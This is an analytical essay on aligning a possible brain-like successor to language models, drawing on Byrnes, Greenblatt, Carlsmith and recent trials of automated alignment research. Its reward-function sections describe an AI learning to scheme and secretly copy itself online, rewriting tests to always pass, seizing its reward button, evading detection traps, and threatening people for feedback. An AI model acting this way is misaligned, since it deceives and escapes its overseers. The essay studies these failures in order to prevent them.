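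*Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises in Russian an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind on how AI might develop after AGI. He treats new paradigms as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, large groups of cooperating AIs and recursive self-improvement. He says researchers have not agreed whether existing architectures can overcome their weaknesses in continual learning and forming new concepts.

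This funding doesn't show that anyone is close to building a brain-like successor, but it makes one of Alexander's arguments less reassuring. He suggests that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while bigger language models keep getting better, so work on the successor will begin only once language models stop improving. Assistants would then be as good as language models ever get by the time people needed them. But Silver, LeCun, Sutton or an unknown academic could succeed while language models are still improving.

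### Who finds the successor

Either people or language models may find the new paradigm. Byrnes expects people to find it, and he thinks language models will help them as search engines and programming tools always have.

So far the evidence from OpenAI mostly fits this. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the company's November report, says people supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining staff said they had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. These are recollections by the company's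 own staff, and they concern improvements to language models, which should be easier for a language model to suggest than a replacement for language models.

If people are the ones who discover how to build a brain-like successor, a small team could have the right idea next year, before assistants are much use for alignment research, or in 2045, long afterwards.

If language models build the brain-like successor mostly by themselves, then models that are very capable at AI research must exist before it does. That timing supports the case for using assistants to align the successor, but it does not guarantee that they will do good alignment research. A search for better learning algorithms can score each candidate by how well it learns, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a reward function would make a powerful planner care about people. Language models might therefore find an algorithm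 that works without knowing how to make it safe.

Capable assistants would also speed up whatever work remained after the discovery. Suppose the new paradigm still needs 30 years of one person's labour to become superintelligent. A thousand assistants working at human speed could do this in 11 days if the work divided perfectly among them. It wouldn't in practice, but the assistants could still make the time between the discovery and superintelligence very short, even though they also make a favourable order likely.

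Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares whether language models find the new paradigm, because he is concerned with what happens after the shift and many others already work on the period before it. The question matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to align language models, since Hua's case for indirect transfer depends partly on those models helping to create the successor.

### Byrnes's case for a short window

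The subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1* is "Brain in a box in a basement", and Byrnes means it fairly literally. He thinks that once the new paradigm does anything impressive and clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts millions of person-years between the same two points. He guesses that getting from one to the other will take two years at most, and that a single training run might cross both thresholds within the same week.

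He also expects training to take very little computing power. He guesses that AI at human level and human speed would need about one consumer graphics card, even to train it from random weights. This is a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022. In practice he imagines researchers using ten or so data-centre chips and reaching an adult human level in a couple of weeks. He does not defend these figures in the essay, but refers to an older piece.

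Byrnes concludes, mainly from the example of the human brain, that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and nobody has found. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and there was not much evolution between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, science and computers without any further change to that design.

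If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a compact algorithm can produce general intelligence. His argument for a short window also requires that a half-understood version of the algorithm be nearly useless. He bases this claim on a comparison with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero could not copy human players, so it had to start from random moves. Getting it to the level of a skilled person was hard, but making it far better than any person took very little extra work.

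Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would lack the head start that language models get from imitation, so anything that could stop it from surpassing people would also have stopped it from catching up with them. Language models make its rise seem more sudden, because a new kind of AI will attract little attention until it can do things that they can't. He compares the likely status of brain-like AI shortly before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today, a niche field with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses.

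Developers of language models have found many ways to get the same results from less computing power, which suggests that a new paradigm might also need years of refinement. In a reply added in July 2026, Byrnes says the usual account of this progress is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes the improvements to features of language models that brain-like AGI would not share, particularly their reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power.

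He concludes that people must work out alignment and safe testing before the new paradigm seems relevant at all. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could slow down deliberately, but he expects this to gain months at best. Secrecy would also limit how much assistants could help, because only the group's own assistants could study the real algorithm. Publishing the algorithm would let everyone's assistants work on the problem, but it would also let everyone else build the AI.

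Byrnes argues against waiting for the successor itself to help with alignment research. He thinks that by the time a brain-like AGI could contribute, it could very easily invent superintelligence. That would take only a little more trial and error, whereas alignment would still need difficult conceptual work. If the AI were not already aligned, it would at best try to impress people with its answers. This is a reason to get help from another kind of AI, and Byrnes is "all for" using language models where possible, but he doesn't expect them to be good enough to make much difference.

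### Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the essay. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He assumed that nobody was deliberately holding back progress, and said he would probably go slightly higher in a considered forecast, out of respect for people who disagreed with him. He also gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, it will make a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. He expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

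Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about takeoff speed than the 3% figure makes it seem. That figure is for a takeoff of under two weeks, while Byrnes allows up to two years, so an 18-month takeoff would surprise neither of them. They disagree more about how useful the new kind of AI would be during takeoff. Greenblatt expects useful early versions, while Byrnes expects almost nothing useful from it until the end.

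Greenblatt argues that people usually get something to work inefficiently before they get it to work efficiently. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Ineffable Intelligence fits this pattern so far. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. An expensive early version would give assistants a real system to study, but it could also be dangerous, since an AI able to automate AI research is not made safe by needing a lot of hardware.

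Greenblatt also expects bad versions of the new AI before good ones. Another commenter agreed, arguing that evolution can only keep a change if it is useful by itself. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each one should make an AI somewhat smarter, and researchers might need a long time to find them all. A third reader objected that engineers are not repeating evolution. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes agrees that worse versions will come first, but he thinks they will be too weak to impress anyone until the work is almost done.

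The new paradigm might also incorporate language models. Greenblatt expects developers to use them as components, or to train brain-like systems partly by imitation, because this would give useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks that imitation would get in the way. A person who hears something she doesn't understand says "huh?", and he doubts that she would learn faster if a device in her head made her repeat the words instead. He adds that his estimate starts only when the new AI does something that language models can't, so even years of hybrids no better than language models would not refute it.

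They also read the history of game-playing programs differently. Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. He measures skill in standard deviations among human players, and estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four per tenfold increase in computing power. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimates would require 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI that is matching top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase.

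This difference in slope has a large effect on the computing power needed. At three standard deviations per tenfold increase, gaining 5.5 standard deviations would take about 70 times the computing power, so a developer who had started with ten chips would need 700. At 1.2, it would take about 38,000 times, or 380,000 chips, unless the algorithm improved in the meantime. A large AI company could easily get 700 chips, but few organisations could get 380,000. Alexander's essay still gives a reason to worry, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the data centres for the next paradigm already exist.

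Greenblatt cites the enormous investment in AI as evidence for his view that takeoff will be gradual, because people who expected a gradual takeoff predicted this investment and people who expected a sudden one did not. He thinks this evidence favours the gradual view by about two to one, so someone who had been 90% confident in a sudden takeoff should still be about 82% confident. Even that shift may be too large if the successor is not a language model, since nearly all the investment has gone into language models.

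One point from the exchange about Go supports the case for assistants. Byrnes had compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing power. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, but if it is even roughly right, capable assistants would arrive first and have a year or two to work.

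### How much research fits into the window

Assistants probably can't speed up every part of the research, so a window of a year or two might not be enough. Some experiments have to run in sequence, because the result of one determines what the next should be, and people need time to read, argue and decide.

Suppose that making a brain-like AGI safe would take people five years, and that assistants can do 80% of the work ten times as fast. The 80% shrinks from four years to 0.4, but the rest still takes one year, so the programme takes 1.4 years. If the assistants were infinitely fast, it would still take a year. In general, if assistants speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, a programme of *T* years takes

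T × (1 − p + p/s).

The programme in the example would fit into the longest window that Byrnes allows, but not into a one-year window, however fast the assistants became. Beyond a certain speed, shrinking the part they can't help with saves more time than making them faster. If assistants could speed up 95% of the programme tenfold, it would take about nine months. Finishing in six months would require a tenfold speedup of every part, including the parts in which people make decisions.

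Greenblatt's estimate for assistants better than the top human experts is much more hopeful. He imagines a company that gets three million years of AI labour per year from copies that each run at 50 times human speed, and spends a fifth of it on alignment. Two months would then provide as much work as 10,000 leading experts could do in about eight years. He stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. The estimate also applies better to thinking than to experiments. If training a brain-like AGI takes two weeks, as Byrnes supposes, two months allow only four rounds of experiments that each build on the last. Cheap training would let assistants run thousands of variations in each round, but they would still have to wait two weeks for the results.

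Assistants could save time by starting before the paradigm exists. If they and their human colleagues had already finished three years' worth of the five-year programme, the remaining two would take about seven months at the original rate. The rate might not hold, though, because the remaining work would be the part that requires a working successor, and much of that would be waiting for training runs. If assistants could speed up only half of it, those two years of work would take 1.1 years.

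## The research problems a brain-like successor would pose

A research assistant needs more specific problems than "align the successor", and Byrnes's work suggests four. People would need to write a reward function that makes an AI care about them, and prevent the AI from satisfying a badly written reward function to the letter. They would also need to keep the AI's learned goals from diverging from the reward in new situations, and keep its motives stable as it continues to learn.

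### Writing a reward function that yields concern for people

A reward function is a small part of a program's code, but it largely determines what the program ends up doing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a program like AlphaZero that learns the board game Reversi. The program gets better and better at winning if a win earns +1 and a loss −1, but swapping the signs makes it get better and better at losing.

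Nobody knows how to write code that detects whether an AI cares about people, though code that detects a win at Reversi is easy to write. Developers might instead use a network trained on human ratings, as they do with language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects this to fail because the reward function of a brain-like AGI would have to build all of its behaviour, not just adjust behaviour already learned by imitation. This takes much stronger optimisation, which tends to find odd cases that the rating network scores too highly. When this happens to a language model, it prints harmless nonsense, but Byrnes expects a more powerful learner to pursue a strange goal competently.

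Ratings also depend on what the raters can see. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on an AI's outward behaviour and the state of the world, as almost all existing ones do. His companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, describes how such a function could produce a schemer without any fault in the learning algorithm. An AI in training breaks a rule in a small, deniable way, nobody notices, and it gets its reward. After enough repetitions, it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is generally good, and it moves on to bigger violations. In Byrnes's usual example, the AI eventually secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and power.

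### Satisfying the reward too literally

Programmers can also write a reward function that reinforces the wrong behavior. For example, if an AI earns points when its code passes a set of tests, it can earn full points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. A brain-like AGI might understand that its programmers didn't want this, but its reward function would give it no reason to care.

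Programmers can close each loophole they find, but they can't tell the AI to stop looking for more. They want it to find solutions nobody has thought of, and Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that there is no principled difference between a clever solution and a loophole.

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes works through an especially simple case. Programmers connect the reward function to a button on a wall, and a person presses it whenever the AI has done good work. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug because after a few presses, the AI wants more. The programmers would first let the AI learn how the world works and would turn off any competing drives, such as curiosity. They would also let it watch the person press the button, so that it connects the reward with the press.

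Byrnes calls it a terrible plan to use an AI that cares only about having a button pressed, but he thinks it would work for a while. A person could give the AI $100,000 and promise to press the button if it makes $1 billion. To discourage crime, the person could wait a year before pressing and have lawyers and accountants look for anything suspicious. This takes no special skill at supervising AI. But the arrangement lasts only until the AI finds an easier way to get the button pressed.

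### Why the AI would seize the button

Some invented numbers show how the AI would compare its options. Suppose that honest work earns one press a day, and that the AI plans 100 days ahead. Honest work then brings 100 presses. Seizing the button would take 20 days, during which the AI earns nothing, but afterwards it could get 50 presses a day:

20 × 0 + 80 × 50 = 4,000.

A planner that maximises expected reward will choose to seize the reward button, even if it doesn't dislike its programmers or want power for its own sake.

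The developers could limit the AI to short tasks. Over *T* days, seizure brings 50(*T* − 20) presses and honest work brings *T*, so honest work brings more if *T* is less than about 20.4. An AI that never looked further ahead than that would not face this temptation, but it would also have no interest in a company that takes years to build or a reward that arrives after a year of checks.

Alternatively, they could punish attempts at seizure. Let *p* be the probability that people catch the AI in time, and let *P* be the penalty, measured in presses. If the AI earns nothing else when they catch it, the expected reward from trying is

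4,000(1 − p) − Pp.

This is more than the 100 presses from honest work whenever

p < 3,900/(4,000 + P).

With no penalty, people would have to catch more than 97.5% of attempts to make honesty the better choice for the AI. A penalty of 1,000 lowers this to 78%, and a penalty of 10,000 to about 28%. Large penalties help as long as *p*, the chance of catching an attempt, stays high. But *p* falls as the AI gets better at deceiving people, and once the AI controls the reward system, nobody can penalize it.

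Extra tests work mainly by raising *p*. Developers might stage fake opportunities to seize the button, so that the AI can never be sure one is real. If it thinks that nine out of ten are traps, and it loses only its 100 days of reward when caught in one, it still expects to gain 400 presses by trying. Adding a penalty of 1,000 changes this to −500, so the AI doesn't try. If it then learns to recognise some of the traps, so that only three quarters of the opportunities it acts on are fake, the expected gain becomes positive again and seizure is worthwhile. The AI's goal is the same in all of these cases.

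A more ambitious idea, which Byrnes quotes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is to change how much the AI values additional rewards. The AI would want secret strings of numbers, or tokens, which its keepers could destroy if it tried to take them. The first token would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could have, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on. Even a 1% risk of losing the next token would then outweigh the value of thousands of extra ones. Bostrom recognised that the AI might doubt its keepers' promises and take the tokens anyway. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give a chosen utility function to an AI that learns its goals from reward. He thinks secret tokens would be only marginally better than a button.

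Someone might also use the button to get the AI to do alignment research, by promising a press for a good plan. Byrnes thinks the idea is not completely crazy, but the AI might produce a plan that is convincing but wrong. He finds it more interesting to have two copies debate the plan, with a press for the winner. But both copies would have a strong interest in controlling the buttons, so they might cooperate to seize them instead. He expects that subverting the arrangement would be easier than solving alignment and explaining the solution to a person.

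### Goals that diverge from the reward

The button example assumes that the AI wants what its reward function rewards. Byrnes considers this assumption reasonable for a button, because a press is easy to notice and comes immediately before the reward. With a more abstract aim, such as being helpful, the AI may learn to want something else.

The AI relies on its critic to choose plans, and the critic may be wrong about plans unlike any the AI has tried. Usually the AI finds out by trying them. An AI that wrongly expects reward from some other red button will press it, get nothing, and learn that it was mistaken.

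Byrnes thinks this correction can fail in two situations. One is an irreversible action, such as editing the reward function or building another AI. The other is an action that the AI deliberately avoids, so that its critic is never trained on the reward the action would have produced. People sometimes do both with addictive drugs. They refuse to try a drug that would be rewarding because of their learned values, and some take medicines such as naltrexone that make opioids less rewarding. This is sensible for the person, but if an AI did the same, the programmer who wrote its reward function would have lost control of the result.

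A reader of *Reward button alignment* doubted that even the reward button would produce a predictable goal. Addicts often wish they were free of the drug, and a very capable AI might remove the part of itself that wants the button pressed, or seek an internal state like the one a press causes. Byrnes answered that addicts have other drives that compete with the drug, and that the programmers in his scenario would have turned such drives off. But he admitted that he can't predict what the AI would do once it had power. It might force people to keep pressing the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons.

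Researchers can't solve this problem just by making the critic fit the reward function more closely, because the AI would then exploit the function's mistakes more fully. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the AI may learn to threaten people until they give good feedback. Stopping the critic's learning early would leave some of those mistakes unexploited, but it would also leave the AI with half-formed goals to apply in new situations. Byrnes has no general solution. He thinks researchers may be able to stop only some kinds of learning, and only in certain situations.

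### Keeping motives stable while the AI learns

A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its developers had tested it, so new knowledge could change its behaviour even if its goal stayed the same. Suppose that at first the AI would need 99 of its 100 days to seize the button. That would leave time for only 50 presses, so it works honestly. If it then learns enough on the job about locks and people to seize the button in 20 days, it could get 4,000 presses by doing so.

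The goal may also change as the AI's concepts change. Suppose an AI learned to want people to stay in control at a time when control meant that they could switch it off. Later it becomes so persuasive that it can determine what they decide. It then has to work out whether people it has persuaded are still in control, and its training may contain no answer.

Byrnes expects an AI's early training to matter little in the long run compared with its reward function and what it experiences after release, because programmers can design its "childhood environment" but not the real world. He compares programmers to parents, who can influence a child's behaviour at home but have much less influence once the child has lived for years in a distant city.

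Researchers could try to look inside the AI and check its motives as it learns. In the revised introduction, Byrnes points out that they might have to understand millions of entries in its world model, some of which have no simple description, and repeatedly pause the AI to recheck them. A competitor that didn't pause its AI would get ahead.

### Reverse-engineering human social instincts

Byrnes looks to the human brain for a reward function because people go on learning all their lives and many of them still care about each other. His essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* tries to explain how the brain produces this care. This is hard to explain because innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can detect only simple things, such as a face or a voice, while social feelings respond to much more complicated thoughts, such as the thought that a colleague is disappointed. The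 cortex has to learn the concepts in these thoughts, so the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them.

Fear of spiders shows how the two could connect. An innate circuit in the brainstem detects a skittering movement and makes a person jumpy. It also forces their attention onto the spider, so that the brain doesn't associate the fright with whatever they were daydreaming about. Other circuits learn to predict the reaction from the person's thoughts, and eventually the mere mention of a spider behind them makes them jumpy.

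Byrnes thinks that faces and voices train a similar detector for thinking about another person. When it fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings, so any signal about feelings from the cortex at that moment indicates what the other person feels. Another circuit could turn this into reward, so that a friend's happiness feels pleasant and a friend's suffering feels unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that the same circuit makes people want admiration, because someone who has just made eye contact with you is often thinking about you.

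This arrangement differs from a behaviourist reward function because a thought alone can bring reward or punishment. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines a deal in which a distant planet of peaceful aliens dies and his spouse gets a bubble tea. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because thinking about the aliens' suffering immediately feels bad. He also thinks the brain updates its detector for other people mainly when people are present. Otherwise it might learn from their absence that hurting them has no consequences.

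If the AI in the button example had such a reward function, the probability of detection might no longer affect its decision. Suppose that thinking through a seizure and carrying it out reduced the AI's reward by 5,000 presses' worth, whether or not anyone noticed. The total would be 4,000 − 5,000 = −1,000 even if *p* were zero. But the programmers would need a detector that recognises such thoughts reliably, and keeps recognising them as the AI finds new ways to think.

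### How much of the programme exists

Byrnes says he is very confident about the innate detectors and the circuits that learn to predict reactions, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure about his account of the specific social circuits, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), revised in May, is still labeled a sketch.

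Adam Marblestone makes a related case for this research in his Asterisk essay. He proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. AI researchers, he says, have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals should drive the learning. He suggests comparing the innate circuits of related species with different social instincts to find the brain's methods of teaching itself, which engineers could adapt without copying the whole brain.

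Marblestone describes several findings that fit Byrnes's theory. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how closely a note matches an older bird's song, but these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. This suggests that a brain can compute rewards from a remembered standard and change them with the social situation. Lischinsky and Lin independently propose, in *Neural mechanisms of aggression across species*, that some animals have hardwired circuits that carry signals from provoking sights or smells to a core aggression circuit, which is partly in the hypothalamus.

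These findings make innate social circuits plausible, but they do not test the circuit Byrnes proposes for compassion. Marblestone, whom Byrnes thanks as a collaborator, acknowledges that the theory is incomplete as biology and as an algorithm. He thinks testing it properly would require huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. If Byrnes is right that the window will last at most two years, this work must start before the successor exists.

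Even a complete account of human instincts would not give engineers a finished reward function. The proposed circuit for compassion also produces spite towards people one dislikes, and Byrnes suspects that people have a separate drive to be feared. Engineers would have to decide what to leave out, without knowing whether the rest would still work.

In *My AGI safety research*, a December 2025 review of his progress, Byrnes considered two types of plan: giving an AI human-like social instincts, or directly planting specific desires in it, such as the wish to obey the law. He thought both had severe problems that might be impossible to solve. His main worry about the first was that social instincts may have good effects only in a being that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has overwhelming power. The second seemed to clash with continual learning, because the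 planted desires would have to survive everything the AI learned later. He did not yet know what an AGI with human-like instincts would do, and planned to work on that in 2026. In July he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

### A field of reward function design

Byrnes wants researchers to study reward functions as a subject in its own right, combining neuroscience, AI and alignment. Few people do so now, and he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. A few ideas already exist, such as rewarding curiosity, giving intermediate rewards that guide learning, and inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. He hopes for dozens more, and says a proof that no suitable reward function exists would also be useful.

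A commenter on *Reward Function Design* recommended two mathematical papers on the subject. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* proposes changing an AI's goal so that the AI stays useful but accepts being shut down, and *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* proposes a way to remove the incentive to fool monitors. The commenter warned that researchers had tested both proposals only on toy models. The shutdown proposal also needs an AI that actually maximises its reward, but Byrnes's account of compassion depends on limiting how closely some learned values follow the reward, so the shutdown proposal may be hard to combine with his approach.

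Another commenter, on *We need a field of reward function design*, doubted that any single reward number could be safe by itself, because a very capable AI that maximises one number in an open-ended world will tend towards extreme solutions. On this view, reward is only one part of the design, along with the training environment, restrictions on the AI and tools for looking inside it. If so, assistants that worked only on reward functions might do that work well but neglect the other parts.

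### Which answers people could check

Carlsmith calls work "conceptual research" if people can't check it mainly by experiment or formal proof and instead have to think about whether its arguments are right. He considers people's record of reaching agreement this way much weaker than their record with experiments and proofs. Each of the four problems includes experimental, formal and conceptual work.

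| Problem | Experiment | Formal proof | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for people | Find the circuits behind social feelings and try simple versions in small learners | Show that an agent with a given reward would accept shutdown | Decide what the AI should care about, and whether human instincts suit a much faster mind |
| Literal satisfaction | See which loopholes existing learners find | Show that honest work earns the most reward in a fully described toy world | Judge whether the rule captures what people want in the real world |
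| Diverging goals | Change the environment after training and see what the agent pursues | Limit the critic's possible error under stated assumptions | Judge whether those assumptions hold for plans nobody has imagined |
| Continual learning | Track an agent's choices over a long period of learning | Show that an update rule preserves a stated goal | Decide what the goal means after the AI's concepts change |

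A proof is only as useful as its assumptions. In the button example, it is easy to prove that a penalty of 1,000 deters seizure when people catch 90% of attempts. But the proof is not evidence that people would catch 90%, and a capable AI would be trying to lower that rate. Carlsmith does expect automated experiments to help with conceptual work indirectly, since assistants could use them to test and improve how people evaluate research.

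Byrnes finds neuroscience much easier than alignment research, partly because there is already plenty of experimental evidence about brains. Also, a question about how the brain works certainly has an answer, whereas there may be no way to align a brain-like AGI. Researchers may therefore make progress on understanding social instincts sooner than on using them in an AI.

### What can begin before the successor exists

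Assistants could start studying the brain immediately by looking for conflicts between Byrnes's proposed circuits and published experiments, and by suggesting measurements that would distinguish his theory from others. For example, to find the brain's detector for other people, he suggests locating an innate face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each place they reach. People would still have to run the laboratory experiments.

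Toy agents can also show some of the failures. A researcher could put a reward button in a small simulated world, vary how hard it is to seize, and see when a learner changes its behaviour. They could then use a detector to penalise certain internal states and check whether the learner evades the detector. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggested that an agent might treat reward as imperfect evidence of what is valuable, which would give it a reason to avoid irreversible actions. Researchers could test this idea with toy agents too.

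Existing reinforcement learners offer harder tests, because researchers can move them to new environments or let them keep learning for a long time. But if one misbehaves, its programmers can turn it off, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep producing impressive results until an AI can anticipate and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it wants. A method that survives many rounds of this routine could still fail against such an AI.

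Byrnes says he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, and he doesn't think the lack of a scheming AI to experiment on is holding him back. If he is right, assistants would be most useful now for proposing reward functions and finding flaws in them. Later experiments on the successor could show whether its critic generalises as the toy agents' critics did, and how quickly its goals change as it learns.

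## How well assistants do research on unfamiliar systems

Even with plenty of time, assistants would be of little use if they could not understand the successor. Most trials of automated research have tested language models on problems about language models, which they have read a great deal about. They would know less about a brain-like AGI, though the gap would be much larger for some parts of the work than for others.

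The easiest kind of unfamiliar work is a **new task** in a known field. Comparing Byrnes's proposed circuits with published experiments would be new, but an assistant could rely on the textbooks and methods of neuroscience. A harder kind applies a known method to a **new architecture**. For example, researchers know how to train a hidden goal into a language model and then look for it, and an assistant might have to do the same with a learner that never writes down its reasoning. The hardest kind needs **new concepts**, which are not in any training data because nobody has published them. If a brain-like AGI's motives changed in a way that no existing theory describes, someone would have to invent concepts to describe the change.

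These three grades depend on both the subject and the model's training data. General relativity is a standard topic for today's models, but its concepts would be new to a model trained only on text from 1910. Once people had written about a successor for a year, it would be more familiar to the next generation of assistants.

### Alignment failures that a benchmark can measure

The most successful trial so far tested new tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten common failures in small open models (two to seven billion parameters). The failures included deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

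For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

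(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement they achieved, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting one badly designed test. A method that achieved 40% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of about 27% but a geometric mean of zero.

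For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in longer conversations, in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

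The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Among 150 equally good methods whose scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

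The agents relied heavily on existing research. Of their methods for stopping a model from giving in to users, 98% had the model learn from its own better answers, which builds on a published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier work in one run, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. A single run is weak evidence, but the difference matters for the successor because there would be few papers on aligning a brain-like AGI and no established benchmarks. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the agents' results.

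In an experiment closer to bootstrapping, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This shows that a model can do useful alignment work on a somewhat stronger one. But both were Anthropic language models, so the assistant did not have to deal with a new architecture.

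### Questions that have no score

Researchers often have to decide what to measure and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents make these decisions. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each question to an agent, and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to review the result.

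One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has been given data unlike what it can handle. The second question is a small step towards studying a new architecture, because the model that the agent had to study was not a language model, though there was published work on it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using Claude, and rented GPUs.

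The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with ideas much like the original authors' ideas. They dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no signal inside the model would work.

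Dismissing an effect because a few small experiments missed it is a mistake. Suppose the effect is real but each experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting it. Three independent experiments will all miss it 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. An assistant that made this mistake might try a good reward function on a few toy agents and report that it was useless.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

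Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the trials suggest that the agents did well on benchmarks in large part because they got immediate feedback when an idea failed.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed less than half of those successful tasks alone, and must have completed an even smaller share of all the tasks they attempted, since some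 failed. The tasks were new but in a familiar field, and OpenAI was measuring its own product.

### Why proof-checked mathematics is a favourable case

Language models have made more impressive progress on open mathematical problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

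A proof checker makes it practical to try very many times. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

Suppose an assistant makes about 5,000 attempts at a proof, and about five are correct. A reliable checker will accept the correct proofs and reject all the others. Human reviewers who recognise every correct proof but also accept 1% of the wrong ones will accept about five correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the proofs they accept will be right. More attempts won't improve this percentage. Judging alignment proposals is more like relying on the human reviewers, because no program can check whether an argument about a new kind of mind is sound.

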